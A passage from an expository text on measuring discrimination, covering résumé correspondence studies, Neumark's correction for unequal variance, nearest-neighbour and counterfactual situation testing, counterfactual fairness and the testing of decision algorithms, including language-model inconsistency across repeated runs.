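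Men and women were equally likely to hear back overall, but the gap between them varied more across companies than the racial gap did. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so someone who saw only the average would have concluded that sex made no difference.

Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants. They set the false discovery rate at 5 percent, so they would expect no more than about one of the 23 to be on the list by mistake. But discrimination need not occur everywhere in these companies. They could show only that it occurred in at least 20 percent of the jobs there, compared with at least 7 percent of all jobs in the study. A Black applicant rejected by one of the 23 companies has good reason to be suspicious, but doesn't yet know whether the store that rejected her discriminates.

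### From an average to one applicant

We can infer even less about a single application from the average effect. Each application in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study belongs to one of four types: the employer would call the applicant back under either name, under neither, only under the white name, or only under the Black name. The 9.65 percent callback rate for white names is the combined share of the first and third types, and the 6.45 percent rate for Black names is the combined share of the first and fourth. The third type must therefore be 3.2 percentage points more common than the fourth.

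The name therefore lost a Black applicant the callback in at least 3.2 percent of cases. The figure can't exceed 9.65 percent, because employers called back only that share of applicants with white names. Employers gave no callback to 93.55 percent of the applicants with Black names. Of these, between 3.2/93.55 and 9.65/93.55, or about 3 to 10 percent, would have got one with a white name, and the rest would have got none under either name.

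This calculation ignores sampling error, but its conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures. When most applications fail, most rejected applicants would have been rejected anyway, even if discrimination is common enough to make a Black job-seeker's search 50 percent longer. A court that knew only the study's averages could not find it more likely than not that race was the reason for a particular rejection.

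### Several applications to the same job

A regulator can decide which employers to investigate without knowing why any one applicant failed. In *Reasonable Doubt*, Kline and Walters (2021) developed a method for making this decision. They assign each job two callback probabilities, p_w for applicants with white names and p_b for applicants with Black names, and define the job as discriminatory if the two differ. A job can therefore meet the definition before anyone has lost a callback through discrimination.

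If researchers send an employer two applications with white names and two with Black names, and the employer calls back only the two white applicants, how strongly this suggests discrimination depends on how common discrimination is and how often the employer calls applicants back. Suppose 17 percent of jobs exclude Black applicants and the rest treat everyone alike. If each applicant who isn't excluded has a 30 percent chance of a callback, this result occurs at 9 percent of the excluding jobs (0.3²) and at 4.4 percent of the fair ones (0.3² × 0.7²). Since fair jobs are much more common, only 29 percent of the jobs with this result discriminate. If the chance of a callback is 70 percent instead, the result occurs at 49 percent of the excluding jobs and still at 4.4 percent of the fair ones, so 69 percent of the jobs with this result discriminate.

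Real employers vary widely in how many applicants they call, and many call nobody. An employer that calls both white applicants probably calls a large share of all applicants, so it is more surprising when it calls neither Black applicant. Kline and Walters estimate this variation from all the jobs in a study and use it to interpret the result at each one. They applied the method to an experiment by Nunley and others, who had answered 2,305 online advertisements for recent graduates. Kline and Walters concluded that employers discriminated in at least 85 percent of the cases where a job's two white applicants were both called and its two Black applicants were not.

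In the working-paper version of *Reasonable Doubt*, Kline and Walters (2020) also fitted a simpler model with two types of job, one where employers discriminate heavily and one where they don't discriminate at all. This model put the figure at 62 percent, below the supposed minimum of 85 percent. Both calculations rest on estimates, and the disagreement suggests that neither number is precise.

The simpler model implies that 17 percent of jobs discriminate. Kline and Walters used it to work out what a regulator could achieve with ten applications per job, investigating only jobs whose probability of discriminating was high. The regulator would catch 7 to 10 percent of the discriminating jobs and wrongly investigate fewer than 0.2 percent of the others. For 10,000 jobs, that means:

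| | Investigated | Not investigated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 discriminating jobs | 119 to 170 | 1,530 to 1,581 |
| 8,300 other jobs | fewer than 17 | more than 8,283 |

Employers discriminate in at least seven in eight of the investigated jobs, but also in about 16 percent of the jobs that are not investigated, only slightly below the 17 percent in the whole market. An employer therefore could not use the fact that a job was not investigated as a defence.

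An ordinary significance test would do worse in one respect. If the regulator sent four applications to each job and investigated every result significant at the 1 percent level, most of the investigations would be mistaken, because fair jobs far outnumber discriminating ones. The regulator could catch more discriminating jobs by giving the Black applicants stronger résumés than the white ones, as housing enforcement groups do with their testers. In Kline and Walters's simulation, this raised the share caught from about 7.5 to about 10 percent.

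The method assumes that the callbacks from one job are independent. An employer who calls the first suitable applicant and ignores the rest would violate this assumption. Kline and Walters looked for such patterns in two experiments, including one in Mexico City that sent eight applications to each job, and found none. They expect the assumption to fail if researchers send many more applications to each job.

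### Equal averages, unequal spread

*Detecting Discrimination* (Heckman 1998) sets out one of Heckman and Siegelman's objections to matched testers, which applies even if the two groups are equally good on average. Employers usually hire or interview anyone whose expected performance is above some threshold. That performance depends partly on qualities the researcher has matched, such as education, and partly on qualities the researcher hasn't. If the unmatched qualities vary more in one group than in the other, the groups will meet the threshold at different rates.

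Suppose these qualities follow a bell curve with the same average in both groups, but a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 1.5 in group B. The employer sets the same minimum for everyone.

| Position of the bar | Group A passes | Group B passes |
|---|---|---|
| One unit above the average | 15.9% | 25.2% |
| One unit below the average | 84.1% | 74.8% |

Group B has more people whose unmatched qualities are exceptional or very poor. If the matched qualifications are weak, only applicants with exceptional unmatched qualities pass, so group B passes more often. If the matched qualifications are strong, only applicants with very poor unmatched qualities are rejected, so group B is rejected more often. A researcher who sent only weak applicants would therefore report discrimination against group A, and one who sent only strong applicants would report discrimination against group B, although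 the employer treats both groups alike.

Unequal spread can also hide discrimination. If the employer requires group A to score 1 unit above the average and group B to score 1.25 units above it, 20.2 percent of group B pass, compared with 15.9 percent of group A, even though group B faces the higher standard. Heckman says that audits can find discrimination where there is none and disguise it where it exists.

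Heckman also thought that the main audits of the time, which sent pairs of testers to apply for jobs in person, showed little discrimination. In Chicago, employers treated the two testers alike in about 86 percent of 197 audits, and he wrote that "only a zealot" could find pervasive discrimination in such data. But in 75 percent of those audits neither tester got the job, and an employer who rejects both testers may still be biased. In Washington, only the white tester got the job in 46 audits and only the Black tester in 14, which is more than a slight preference. The Denver results give better grounds for distrusting the method, because 10 of the 12 audits that favoured the Black tester came from the same pair of testers.

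The objection about unequal spread is strongest against in-person audits. An employer who meets both testers sees qualities that the coordinator did not match, and can produce the gaps in the table without considering race. In a written application the employer sees much less, and the rest of its contents are unrelated to the name because the researchers assigned names at random. As Bertrand and Mullainathan point out, employers who ignored the names would call back both groups at the same rate. Unequal spread can produce a gap in a correspondence study only if employers use the name to guess how much an applicant's hidden qualities might vary.

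In *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012), Neumark doubts that lawyers regard this as discrimination, because the employer neither dislikes one group nor thinks it worse on average. But the answer to the hypothetical question is that the employer would have called Jamal back had his name been Greg. US guidance that Kline and colleagues quote also forbids hiring decisions based on "stereotypes and assumptions" about race, and an assumption about how much a group varies seems to count.

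Neumark gives a better reason to take the objection seriously. Real applicants' qualifications vary widely, while researchers often send résumés of a single standard. A gap that comes from unequal spread may shrink or reverse for applicants with better or worse résumés. This matters to a complainant whose record is much stronger than the invented ones.

### Neumark's correction

Neumark noticed that researchers can detect unequal spread by sending résumés of different quality. The wider the spread of a group's hidden qualities, the less a better résumé raises the group's chance of passing. In the table, better qualifications raise group A's pass rate from 15.9 to 84.1 percent, but group B's only from 25.2 to 74.8 percent.

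The spread can be recovered by converting each pass rate into a distance from the bar, measured in that group's own standard deviations. Group A moves from 1 below the bar to 1 above it, a change of 2. Group B moves from 0.67 below to 0.67 above, a change of 1.33. If the better qualifications are worth the same to both groups, group B's standard deviation must be 2/1.33 = 1.5 times as large as group A's. Taking group A's standard deviation as the unit, group B starts 0.67 × 1.5 = 1 unit below the bar, the same as group A, so the employer used the same bar for both. If the bar had been a quarter of a unit higher for group B, the same calculation would have given 1.25.

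In Neumark's model, the chances of a callback are

P(callback | white) = Φ(βx − c)

P(callback | Black) = Φ((βx + γ − c)/s).

x measures the qualifications on the résumé, β is how much the employer values them, c is the bar, and s is the spread for Black applicants divided by the spread for white ones. Φ uses the bell curve to convert a distance from the bar into a probability. γ is the amount of discrimination, and it is negative if employers mark Black applicants down. A study with only one level of x can't separate γ from s. With two or more levels, the effect of x is β for white applicants and β/s for Black ones, so the study can estimate s and then γ.

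The correction depends on β being the same for both groups. If employers give Black applicants less credit for the same degree or honours, that is also discrimination, but it would appear in the calculation as a wider spread. Bertrand and Mullainathan's results fit either explanation, since a stronger résumé raised callbacks by 2.3 percentage points for white names and 0.5 for Black names.

Neumark proposes a test for studies that vary several qualifications. If only the spread differs, the effect of every qualification should be smaller for one group by the same proportion. Bertrand and Mullainathan's data passed this test, but data from employers who discounted every qualification of Black applicants by the same fraction would also pass.

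Applying the correction to their data increased the estimated discrimination. The ordinary estimate was that a Black name reduced the chance of a callback by 3 percentage points. After Neumark removed the effect of unequal spread, his main estimates ranged from 5.4 to 8.6 points. These were much less precise, with standard errors of about 4 points instead of 0.6 or 0.7, and the estimated difference in spread was not statistically significant.

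Neumark and Rich, in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (2019), applied the correction to the ten studies they found with suitable data. The findings of discrimination in housing held up. For jobs, just over half of the estimates fell to nearly zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. The correction makes estimates less precise, which may be the only reason some lost significance, but that doesn't explain why others fell to nearly zero or changed sign. Neumark and Rich conclude that the hiring experiments give less clear evidence of discrimination than their published results suggest. Researchers can prepare for the problem by varying the quality of the résumés, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did for other reasons.

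### What else a name signals

Employers may infer social class as well as race from a name. To see whether the names in their study suggested class, Bertrand and Mullainathan looked at the education of mothers in Massachusetts who had given their babies those names. About 92 percent of the mothers of white girls with these names had finished high school, compared with 61 percent of the mothers of Black girls. The gap in callbacks could therefore reflect prejudice against poor families as well as against Black people.

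Black names from better-educated families did not do better than other Black names, as would be expected if class were the explanation. Among the men, 74 percent of Jamals' mothers had finished high school and 53 percent of Leroys', but 6.6 percent of Jamal's résumés got callbacks and 9.4 percent of Leroy's. Aisha had the best-educated mothers among the Black women's names and the lowest callback rate, 2.2 percent. In all four groups (Black and white, men and women), names with better-educated mothers tended to get slightly fewer callbacks, though none of these correlations was statistically significant. With only about 70 résumés for each male name and 200 for each female one, the test could easily have missed a modest effect of class.

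Bertrand and Mullainathan also assigned addresses at random. If employers had avoided Black names because they suggested poverty, an address in a wealthier neighbourhood should have helped Black applicants more than white ones, but it did not. In the larger study, Kline and colleagues found no detectable differences in how employers responded to first names of the same race and sex, even though family background varies among those names.

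These findings count against the idea that employers respond to the social standing of particular names. But employers may still associate all distinctively Black names with poverty, whatever the backgrounds of the families who choose them. An employer who has never met anyone named Jamal is unlikely to know how educated the mothers of men with that name tend to be. To test this possibility, researchers would have to find out what employers assume about the names, which they can't learn from birth records.

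The distinction between an applicant's name and race may matter less in court, where Kline and Walters expect judges to reject as a pretext for discrimination an employer's claim that it used names only as a guide to family background. The distinction matters more for a Black complainant named Michael or Sarah, because the experiments measure the effect of a distinctively Black name. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that their results do not represent the average African American, who may not have such a name. They also note that some employers may not connect the name with race.

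### After the callback

Fictitious applicants cannot attend interviews, so a correspondence study cannot observe job offers. Bertrand and Mullainathan considered this a weakness even compared with the older audits, in which testers could receive offers. They could not use the gap in callbacks to estimate a gap in hiring or pay.

If employers treated everyone fairly after the first stage, a 50 percent advantage in callbacks would become a 50 percent advantage in offers. Bias at the interview could increase that advantage. Bertrand and Mullainathan report that minority testers in earlier audits tended to be less likely to get a second interview, and less likely to be hired even when they got one. Kline and colleagues cite work from 2020 by Quillian, Lee and Oliver in which unequal callbacks predicted later hiring decisions. But an employer could invite Black and white applicants at the same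 rate and then hire only white ones, and a correspondence study would not detect the discrimination. Kline and colleagues therefore caution that equal callbacks would probably not be enough to clear a company.

The method also covers only jobs for which strangers can apply in writing. Bertrand and Mullainathan left out advertisements that asked people to call or appear in person, and fictitious applications cannot test hiring by word of mouth. The larger study covered entry-level jobs at companies with suitable online application systems. A manager who complains that she was passed over for promotion, or paid less than a colleague, will learn little from either experiment about how her employer makes those decisions. She may find more useful comparators in the company's own records.

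## Finding comparators in records of past decisions

A manager passed over for promotion can look for comparators among the other candidates. Suppose her employer kept a table with one row per candidate, listing the candidate's traits, sex and result. Each row is a profile (x, a, y), and a computer can search thousands of them for people who resemble her. Computer scientists call this discrimination discovery.

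Because the table records real decisions about real people, an investigator can study promotions, dismissals and pay, which fictitious applicants never reach. But nobody assigned sex or race at random, as researchers do with names on résumés, so the men and women in the table may differ in many ways. If the table leaves out something that affected the decision, such as an interview, the search cannot account for it.

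### Nearest neighbours

In 2011 Binh Luong Thanh, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini adapted situation testing to recorded decisions. Instead of sending testers to a decision-maker, they looked for similar people who had already applied. For a complaint of sex discrimination by a woman, the method that *Counterfactual Situation Testing* describes works like this:

1. Choose a number k, such as 15 or 30.
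2. Find the k women in the table whose other traits are closest to the complainant's.
3. Find the k men whose other traits are closest to hers.
4. Calculate the share of each group that the decision-maker refused: p₁ for the women and p₂ for the men.
5. Flag the case as possible discrimination if the difference Δp = p₁ − p₂ exceeds a threshold τ, which is often zero.

The method measures how close two people are by averaging their distances on each trait. For a numerical trait, such as years of service, the distance is the difference between their values divided by the range of that trait in the table. For a categorical trait, such as department, the distance is 0 if their values match and 1 if they don't.

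In an invented example, the manager has 8 years of service and an appraisal score of 70. Service in the table ranges over 20 years and appraisals over 50 points. A man with 9 years and a score of 72 is at a distance of (1/20 + 2/50)/2 = 0.045. With k = 4, the search might find these people:

| | Years | Appraisal | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 8 | 72 | 0.020 | refused |
| Woman | 9 | 70 | 0.025 | refused |
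| Woman | 7 | 69 | 0.035 | refused |
| Woman | 8 | 65 | 0.050 | promoted |
| Man | 8 | 71 | 0.010 | promoted |
| Man | 7 | 70 | 0.025 | refused |
| Man | 8 | 67 | 0.030 | promoted |
| Man | 9 | 72 | 0.045 | promoted |

The employer refused three of the four women and one of the four men, so the difference in refusal rates is Δp = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The comparison includes the other women because the manager who complained might have been refused through bad luck. Comparing the two groups gives an estimate of δ, the difference between a comparator's chance of success and hers.

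With k = 4, each side has too few people to rule out chance, but with k = 100, the groups may have to include people who are not much like the manager. If k is large enough, the groups include every woman and every man in the table, and Δp becomes the overall gap between their refusal rates. It then measures group outcomes rather than how one woman was treated. An investigator can prevent this by also setting a maximum distance, the tolerance ε of the usual rule.

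### Which traits should count most

The plain average gives every trait the same weight, whether or not it matters for the decision. Working in a different department adds as much to the distance as the full gap between the shortest and longest service. The range also depends on extreme cases. Adding one employee with 40 years of service could double the range, which would make every other difference in service count half as much.

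Later researchers tried to choose better weights. Zhang, Wu and Wu, in *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery* (2016), estimate how much each trait affects the decision and use these effects to measure similarity, so differences that had no influence on the decision matter less. This resembles the appeal tribunal's reasoning in *Jones*, where qualifications that the interviewers had ignored could not be a material difference. But the weights come from the decision-maker's own behaviour. If an employer gives too much importance to unbroken service, the search will look for men with the same career breaks as the complainant, and the comparison won't reveal that the criterion is a problem.

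*Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis* (Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues, 2016) uses a propensity score, the estimated probability that someone with given traits belongs to the protected group. Comparing people with similar scores makes the groups more alike on average, but people with different traits can have the same score, so someone with a similar score to a complainant may not be a close match for that complainant. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes a method by Lenders and Calders that learns the weights from the data.

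Alvarez and Ruggieri point out that neither Zhang and colleagues' method nor Qureshi and colleagues' accounts for how the protected attribute may have influenced the other traits. In Clara's case, better weights might determine how much papers should count compared with teaching, but the search for comparators would still start from her 12 papers.

### Why an exact match can find nothing

If a bank uses a fixed formula b(x) that ignores sex, comparing exact matches can't reveal anything wrong with it, as with the law school's admission rule. When every neighbour matches exactly, the men and women all get the same result, so Δp is zero however unfair the formula is.

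The older method can therefore flag a case under such a formula only because some neighbours don't match exactly. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* simulates a bank with 5,000 applicants, 1,712 of them women, that lends to anyone whose salary plus five times their account balance exceeds $225,000. With k = 15, the older method flagged 55 women. The neighbouring women had an average total of about $224,800, just below the threshold, while the neighbouring men averaged about $227,900, just above it, so the bank refused 59 percent of these women and 15 percent of these men.

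If that is the explanation, the method should also wrongly flag some women as favoured, and it does. When the researchers used it to look for favoured women, it flagged 45. With k = 100, it flagged 118 women as favoured and 107 as disadvantaged. The flags for favoured women are mistakes because the bank's formula favours nobody on the basis of sex, and the simulation only lowers women's salaries and balances.

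Searching past decisions for comparators makes more sense when the decisions were made by people, or by a formula that uses the protected attribute. A manager who holds women to a higher standard may deny a woman a promotion and give one to a man with an identical record, so closer matches make the evidence stronger. If a rule ignores sex, closer matches only remove pairs that looked like discrimination because their records differed. Any fault in such a rule must lie in how it uses the other traits.

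### Starting the second search somewhere else

Counterfactual situation testing still selects women whose records are close to the complainant's, but it selects men whose records are close to her counterfactual, the profile she would supposedly have had as a man. Abduction, action and prediction produce that profile. In the earlier notation, the older method selects men with a small d(x, x′), and the newer one selects men with a small d(g(x, a), x′). The newer method leaves the women's group unadjusted because women with similar records are assumed to have faced similar disadvantages.

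At the simulated bank, the newer method flagged all 55 women that the older one had found with k = 15, and another 233. The average figures for those 233 cases show where the difference comes from:

| Group | Average salary plus five times balance | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Women near the complainant | $210,003 | 92% |
| Men near the complainant | $209,862 | 99% |
| Men near her counterfactual | $240,284 | 5% |

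Men like Mike, whose records were similar to these women's, did no better than the women. But the loan nearly always went to men like Vincent, who had the records the women would have had if they were men.

The method would not flag the woman whom the researchers use to illustrate it. She earns $35,000 and her male counterfactual earns $50,796, but his total of $120,056 is still far below the bar. In the simulation, men who earn $50,000 have totals of about $125,000, so the bank would refuse the men near her counterfactual as well as the women near her. The difference in refusal rates would be zero, although being a woman has cost her a good deal of money. The method can flag a woman only if the disadvantage changes the decision for people like her.

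### Counterfactual fairness

If the tester has already computed the complainant's counterfactual and can run the bank's formula on it, it is not obvious why anyone needs the neighbours. Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed in 2017, does without them. A decision rule is counterfactually fair to a person if

P(Yₐ = y | x, a) = P(Yₐ′ = y | x, a)

for every possible outcome y. Yₐ is the decision for her with her actual attribute, and Yₐ′ is the decision after the attribute has changed and the model has recalculated everything that depends on it. For a fixed formula, this means that b(x) and b(g(x, a)) must be the same. The rule can use salaries that reflect past discrimination and still satisfy the condition for a particular woman, if correcting her salary would not change the result.

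*Counterfactual Situation Testing* compares the approaches at the simulated bank. One version of the newer method leaves the complainant and her counterfactual out of the two groups, and another includes them, so that each group has k + 1 members. With k = 15, the results are:

| Method | Women flagged | Share of all women |
|---|---|---|
| Older situation testing | 55 | 3.2% |
| Counterfactual situation testing, neighbours only | 288 | 16.8% |
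| The same, with the complainant and her counterfactual | 420 | 24.5% |
| Counterfactual fairness | 376 | 22.0% |

The 376 women are those the bank refused but would have accepted with their computed male profiles. Given the model, this test comes closest to answering the hypothetical question. Even here the profiles are approximate. Every man's salary in the simulation is a multiple of $10,000, so no man earns $50,796. The version that uses only neighbours misses between 88 and 132 of these women. This can happen when a woman's male profile only just qualifies for acceptance but most of the men closest to it do not.

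The version with 420 cases includes all 376 women and 44 others. The researchers present the extra cases as discrimination that can occur even when the bank is counterfactually fair. Their example is a woman whom the bank would refuse either way, although her counterfactual is close to the approval threshold and many men like him get loans. This is possible, but none of the 44 women was in that position. In every one of their cases, the bank approved the counterfactual and all the men near it. Changing the woman's sex did not change her own result, so the bank must have approved her too. The method flagged her because the bank had refused some of the women near her.

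A woman who got her loan would have trouble persuading a court that the bank had treated her less favourably. Her result might still help someone else, because it points to women with slightly lower totals whom the bank refused. The method calculates Δp for every woman in the table, including those who got their loans, so an investigator looking for complainants should first set those women aside.

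The example also shows how easily overall rates can mislead. The 2025 version of *Counterfactual Situation Testing* reports acceptance rates of 13.5 percent for women and 40 percent for men. These add up to the bank's overall acceptance rate of 53.5 percent, so they must be shares of all applicants. The 2023 version gives the rates within each group. The bank refused 60.9 percent of women and 39.2 percent of men, so the gap is about 22 percentage points, not 26.5. In this simulation, the gap disappears when the women's salaries and balances are adjusted to match their computed male profiles, which lowers their refusal rate to 38.7 percent.

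### Thirteen refusals against none

The neighbours are supposed to add a measure of certainty. For one complainant at the simulated bank, 13 of the 16 people in the women's group were refused loans, and none of the 16 in the men's group. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* calculates a lower limit for the true difference in refusal rates:

Δp − 1.645 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n].

Here p₁ is 13/16 = 0.8125, p₂ is 0, and n is 16. The square root is √(0.8125 × 0.1875/16) = 0.098, and multiplying by 1.645 gives 0.16. The lower limit is therefore 0.8125 − 0.16 = 0.65. Since this is above zero, the researchers call the difference statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

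For another complainant, the bank refused all 16 in the women's group and none in the men's. Both p₁(1 − p₁) and p₂(1 − p₂) are then zero, so the formula subtracts nothing and gives a lower limit of 1, which implies complete certainty from a sample of 32 people. But if each woman independently had an 83 percent chance of refusal, all 16 would still be refused about one time in twenty. A court should prefer one of the other formulas for small samples that the researchers mention.

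Neighbours are not repeated trials, and a better formula would not change that. Sixteen tosses of a coin are all evidence about the same coin, but these 16 decisions are about different people. The bank's formula involves no luck, so if the bank ran it again it would refuse the same 13 women. The figure of 13/16 is the share of people near the complainant who fall below the bar, not an 81 percent chance that she would be refused. If a human committee made the decisions, luck might play a part, but the neighbours' records would still differ from hers and from one another's.

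This matters most when the researchers attach these intervals to counterfactual fairness. Of the 376 women whose result would have changed, they count 241 as significant with k = 15 and 352 with k = 250, although the women and the bank are the same in both cases. For a woman whose counterfactual would have got the loan, the uncertainty that matters is whether the model has computed her male counterfactual correctly, and neither group of neighbours can show whether it has. The researchers note that it may be counterintuitive to judge a counterfactual world by how well it fits the actual one.

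Testing many women also increases the number of false alarms. A test at the 5 percent level should give a false alarm for at most one in twenty people who have suffered no discrimination. With 1,712 women, that could mean as many as 86 false alarms. The researchers correct for the number of protected attributes they test, but not for the number of complainants. A simple correction would divide 5 percent by 1,712, so a difference would count only if it had less than about a 1 in 34,000 probability of arising by chance.

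If we treat the neighbours as independent for the sake of argument, the case with 13 refusals passes easily. The probability that 13 refusals among 32 people would all fall in the women's group by chance is about 1 in 620,000. In another case that the paper marks as significant, the bank refused six of the 16 people in the women's group and none in the men's. The probability of that split arising by chance is about 1 in 113, which is far too high to pass.

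The correction applies when an investigator searches the whole table and reports the most striking cases, as when an organisation tests 64 landlords and sues the one with the worst results. It isn't needed for a woman who complained before anyone looked at the table, because only her case is being tested. If the investigator's search prompted her complaint, however, she cannot present her result as though it were the only one tested.

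### The law school

The researchers also applied both methods to the survey of law students, using the invented admission rule with its cut-off of 20.8. Of the 21,790 students, 505 pass. According to the 2023 version of *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, the rule admits 0.94 percent of non-white applicants compared with 2.58 percent of white applicants, and 1.88 percent of women compared with 2.65 percent of men.

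Alvarez and Ruggieri report how many applicants each method flags, using only the neighbours:

| Attribute and k | Older method | Newer method | Newer divided by older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, k = 25 | 40 | 296 | 7.4 |
| Race, k = 50 | 61 | 337 | 5.5 |
| Race, k = 500 | 108 | 605 | 5.6 |
| Gender, k = 25 | 117 | 106 | 0.9 |
| Gender, k = 50 | 229 | 253 | 1.1 |
| Gender, k = 500 | 492 | 605 | 1.2 |

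They write that the newer method "almost triples" the number of cases for race at k = 50, but in their table it finds about five and a half times as many as the older method. For gender, it finds slightly fewer at k = 25 and slightly more at k = 50.

The contrast comes from the fitted equations, in which changing a non-white applicant's race to white adds 1.99 points to the admission score, while changing a woman's gender to male adds only 0.17 because her test score rises slightly and her grades fall. The two methods therefore start searching for men from almost the same place, and small differences in who is nearby can decide which method finds more.

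Counterfactual fairness flags 231 non-white applicants. These should be the people with scores between 18.81 and 20.8, whom the extra 1.99 points would lift over the cut-off. The newer method flags more people, partly because the threshold τ is zero. If the school refused all 50 of an applicant's non-white neighbours and 49 of the 50 white ones, the difference of two percentage points would be enough to flag the applicant. The number of cases rises with k because a larger search is more likely to include at least one admitted white student.

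A higher threshold removes some of these marginal cases. With k = 100, *Counterfactual Situation Testing* finds 400 cases for race if any difference counts, and 376 if the difference must exceed five percentage points. The older method's total falls from 64 to 46.

A method isn't better just because it finds more cases, since one that flagged everyone would find the most. We can compare the simulated bank's results with equations that the researchers wrote, but nobody knows which law school students would have had higher scores without the effects of race, or how much higher. The 337 cases depend on a model that treats the whole average gap in grades and scores as an effect of race. If the estimated effect were smaller, the counterfactuals would be closer to the applicants and the method would generally find fewer cases.

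The researchers acknowledge that testing for indirect discrimination this way "sounds like a self-fulfilling prophecy". The tester assumes that race has lowered the scores, and then finds that a rule based on scores disadvantages non-white applicants. They answer that the result also depends on how heavily the rule weighs the affected traits, and that the decision-maker can still justify using them. The first answer is correct, because the woman in the bank example lost money but did not become a case. The second fits the law on indirect discrimination, which requires the decision-maker to justify such a rule but does not presume that no justification exists.

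The model still needs support from outside the table. The researchers think the people involved should agree on it, and that whether it is the true model is then secondary. Agreement may be realistic when a university reviews its own admissions, but a university defending itself against a claim has a strong incentive to propose a model in which race affects scores less. A court would then have to choose between models, and it could not do so by counting the cases found with each one.

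### Two attributes at once

The law-school data also allow a statistical test of the old legal complaint that Black women can lose a case because a court considers race and sex separately. About 8.4 percent of the students, roughly 1,830 people, are non-white women. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* tests this group in two ways.

In the first, the researchers run the method once for race and once for gender, and count a woman only if both tests flag her. They call this multiple discrimination. In the second, they create a single attribute that is 1 for non-white women and 0 for everyone else, re-estimate the equations with it, and run one test. They call this intersectional discrimination. With k = 15, the results are:

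| Method | Flagged for both race and gender separately | Flagged for the combined attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Older situation testing | 5 | 14 |
| Counterfactual situation testing, neighbours only | 8 | 130 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 5 | 113 |

The newer method finds 16 times as many cases with the combined attribute, including all eight from the separate tests. The researchers had expected the opposite and conclude that the law should recognise intersectional discrimination separately from multiple discrimination.

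The refusal rates behind the other 122 cases suggest a simpler explanation. These are averages for the women whom only the combined test flagged:

| Test | Refused in her own group | Refused in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 96% | 94% |
| Race | 93% | 23% |
| Combined attribute | 93% | 1% |

The race test shows a large gap, while the gender test shows almost none. These women don't count as victims of multiple discrimination because they have to pass both tests. Many could presumably have succeeded with a claim based on race alone, which the researchers say lawyers tend to advise. The results are good evidence that requiring separate proof for each attribute excludes many people, but much weaker evidence of a disadvantage specific to non-white women.

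The combined test is not well suited to finding such a disadvantage, because its comparison group contains white men, white women and non-white men. White students make up about 92 percent of that group, so the test is mostly another comparison by race. The counterfactual is also unclear, because a non-white woman's counterpart could come from any of the three groups, and the model uses a blend of them.

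Considering the attributes together is still useful. If an employer refuses only Black women, a high hiring rate for women in general can hide this, and so can a search for a Black complainant's nearest neighbours. If one in five of the women the search finds is Black, only 20 percent of the women found will have been refused. Comparing the four groups formed by race and sex avoids this, provided that the records contain enough people with similar qualifications in each group.

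## Running an algorithm twice with one attribute changed

Even in good records, a search can find only other people to compare with the complainant. If a program made the decision, an investigator can instead resubmit the complainant's own application with one entry changed. Suppose a bank's program uses each applicant's income, debts and sex, and refuses a woman a loan. The investigator changes "woman" to "man", runs the program again and gets an approval. The investigator then knows how the bank would have treated an otherwise identical man, without having to infer it.

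Running the algorithm twice is like flicking Holland's light switch on and off, because nothing else in the room changes in between. A program that follows fixed steps and keeps no memory of the first application decides the second as if it had come first. If b(x, a) is the program's decision, the tester can observe both b(x, a) and b(x, a′). This answers the hypothetical question for this woman, not just for the average applicant, as long as the question assumes that everything else stays the same.

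A single test of this kind would expose some discriminatory rules. Kim and Eisler, in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (2026), mention that the US employment regulator challenged software used by iTutorGroup that automatically rejected applicants because of their age. The company settled for $365,000. Resubmitting one of the rejected applications with a later date of birth could have revealed the rule.

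### What changing one entry leaves out

Many programs, like the law school's admission rule, never receive an applicant's sex or race, so changing either one does not change the result. Such a program may still disadvantage an ethnic group if it learned from past decisions that did so. Where neighbourhoods are ethnically segregated, postcodes reveal a lot about ethnicity, and the program may mark down members of the group by marking down their postcodes. The unchanged result is therefore weak evidence when an employer offers it as proof that it did not discriminate.

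Changing one entry also leaves the rest of the applicant's history unchanged. If Clara's university had used a program, relabelling her as a man would have produced Mike, with 12 papers, rather than Vincent. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit in its own method for testing medical AI systems, which swaps a one-line description of the patient. The method tests whether the system responds to those words, not what would have happened if the patient had belonged to another group. A program can therefore pass this kind of test and still fail counterfactual fairness, which requires recalculating the person's other traits.

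Even the narrow comparison can go wrong if the altered profile is unlike those in the program's training data. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) examines 1994 US census records in which virtually everyone whose relationship to the householder is "wife" is a woman. Suppose a program is trained on these records to predict income. If a tester changes only the sex of a woman listed as "wife", the program has to predict the income of a male wife. The records contain almost no examples of one, so the prediction may be little better than a guess. The tester could also change "wife" to "husband". That makes the profile realistic, but it treats the relationship entry as part of a person's sex, and people disagree about the same kind of choice in the case of Jamal's degree from Howard.

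### Programs that disagree with themselves

Language models usually choose each word at random, weighted by probability, so the same application can get a yes on one run and a no on the next. To measure how often this happens in medical decisions, Bellibatlu and colleagues gave a model 16 invented cases ten times each without changing a word. Its decision differed in 8.7 percent of pairs of runs, ranging from 2.2 percent for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9 percent for advising caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent.

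Users can often turn off the random drawing by setting a parameter called temperature to zero. This stopped the disagreement in three of the four models the researchers ran on their own machines, but not in one they reached over the internet.

A single pair of runs is therefore weak evidence, and so is a simple count of changed answers. Suppose a model invites a woman to interview in 50 percent of runs, and invites her in 60 percent if the name on her application is a man's. If we run the woman's version twice, the two answers differ half the time (2 × 0.5 × 0.5). Two runs of the man's version differ 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If we run each version once, the answers differ in

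0.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50

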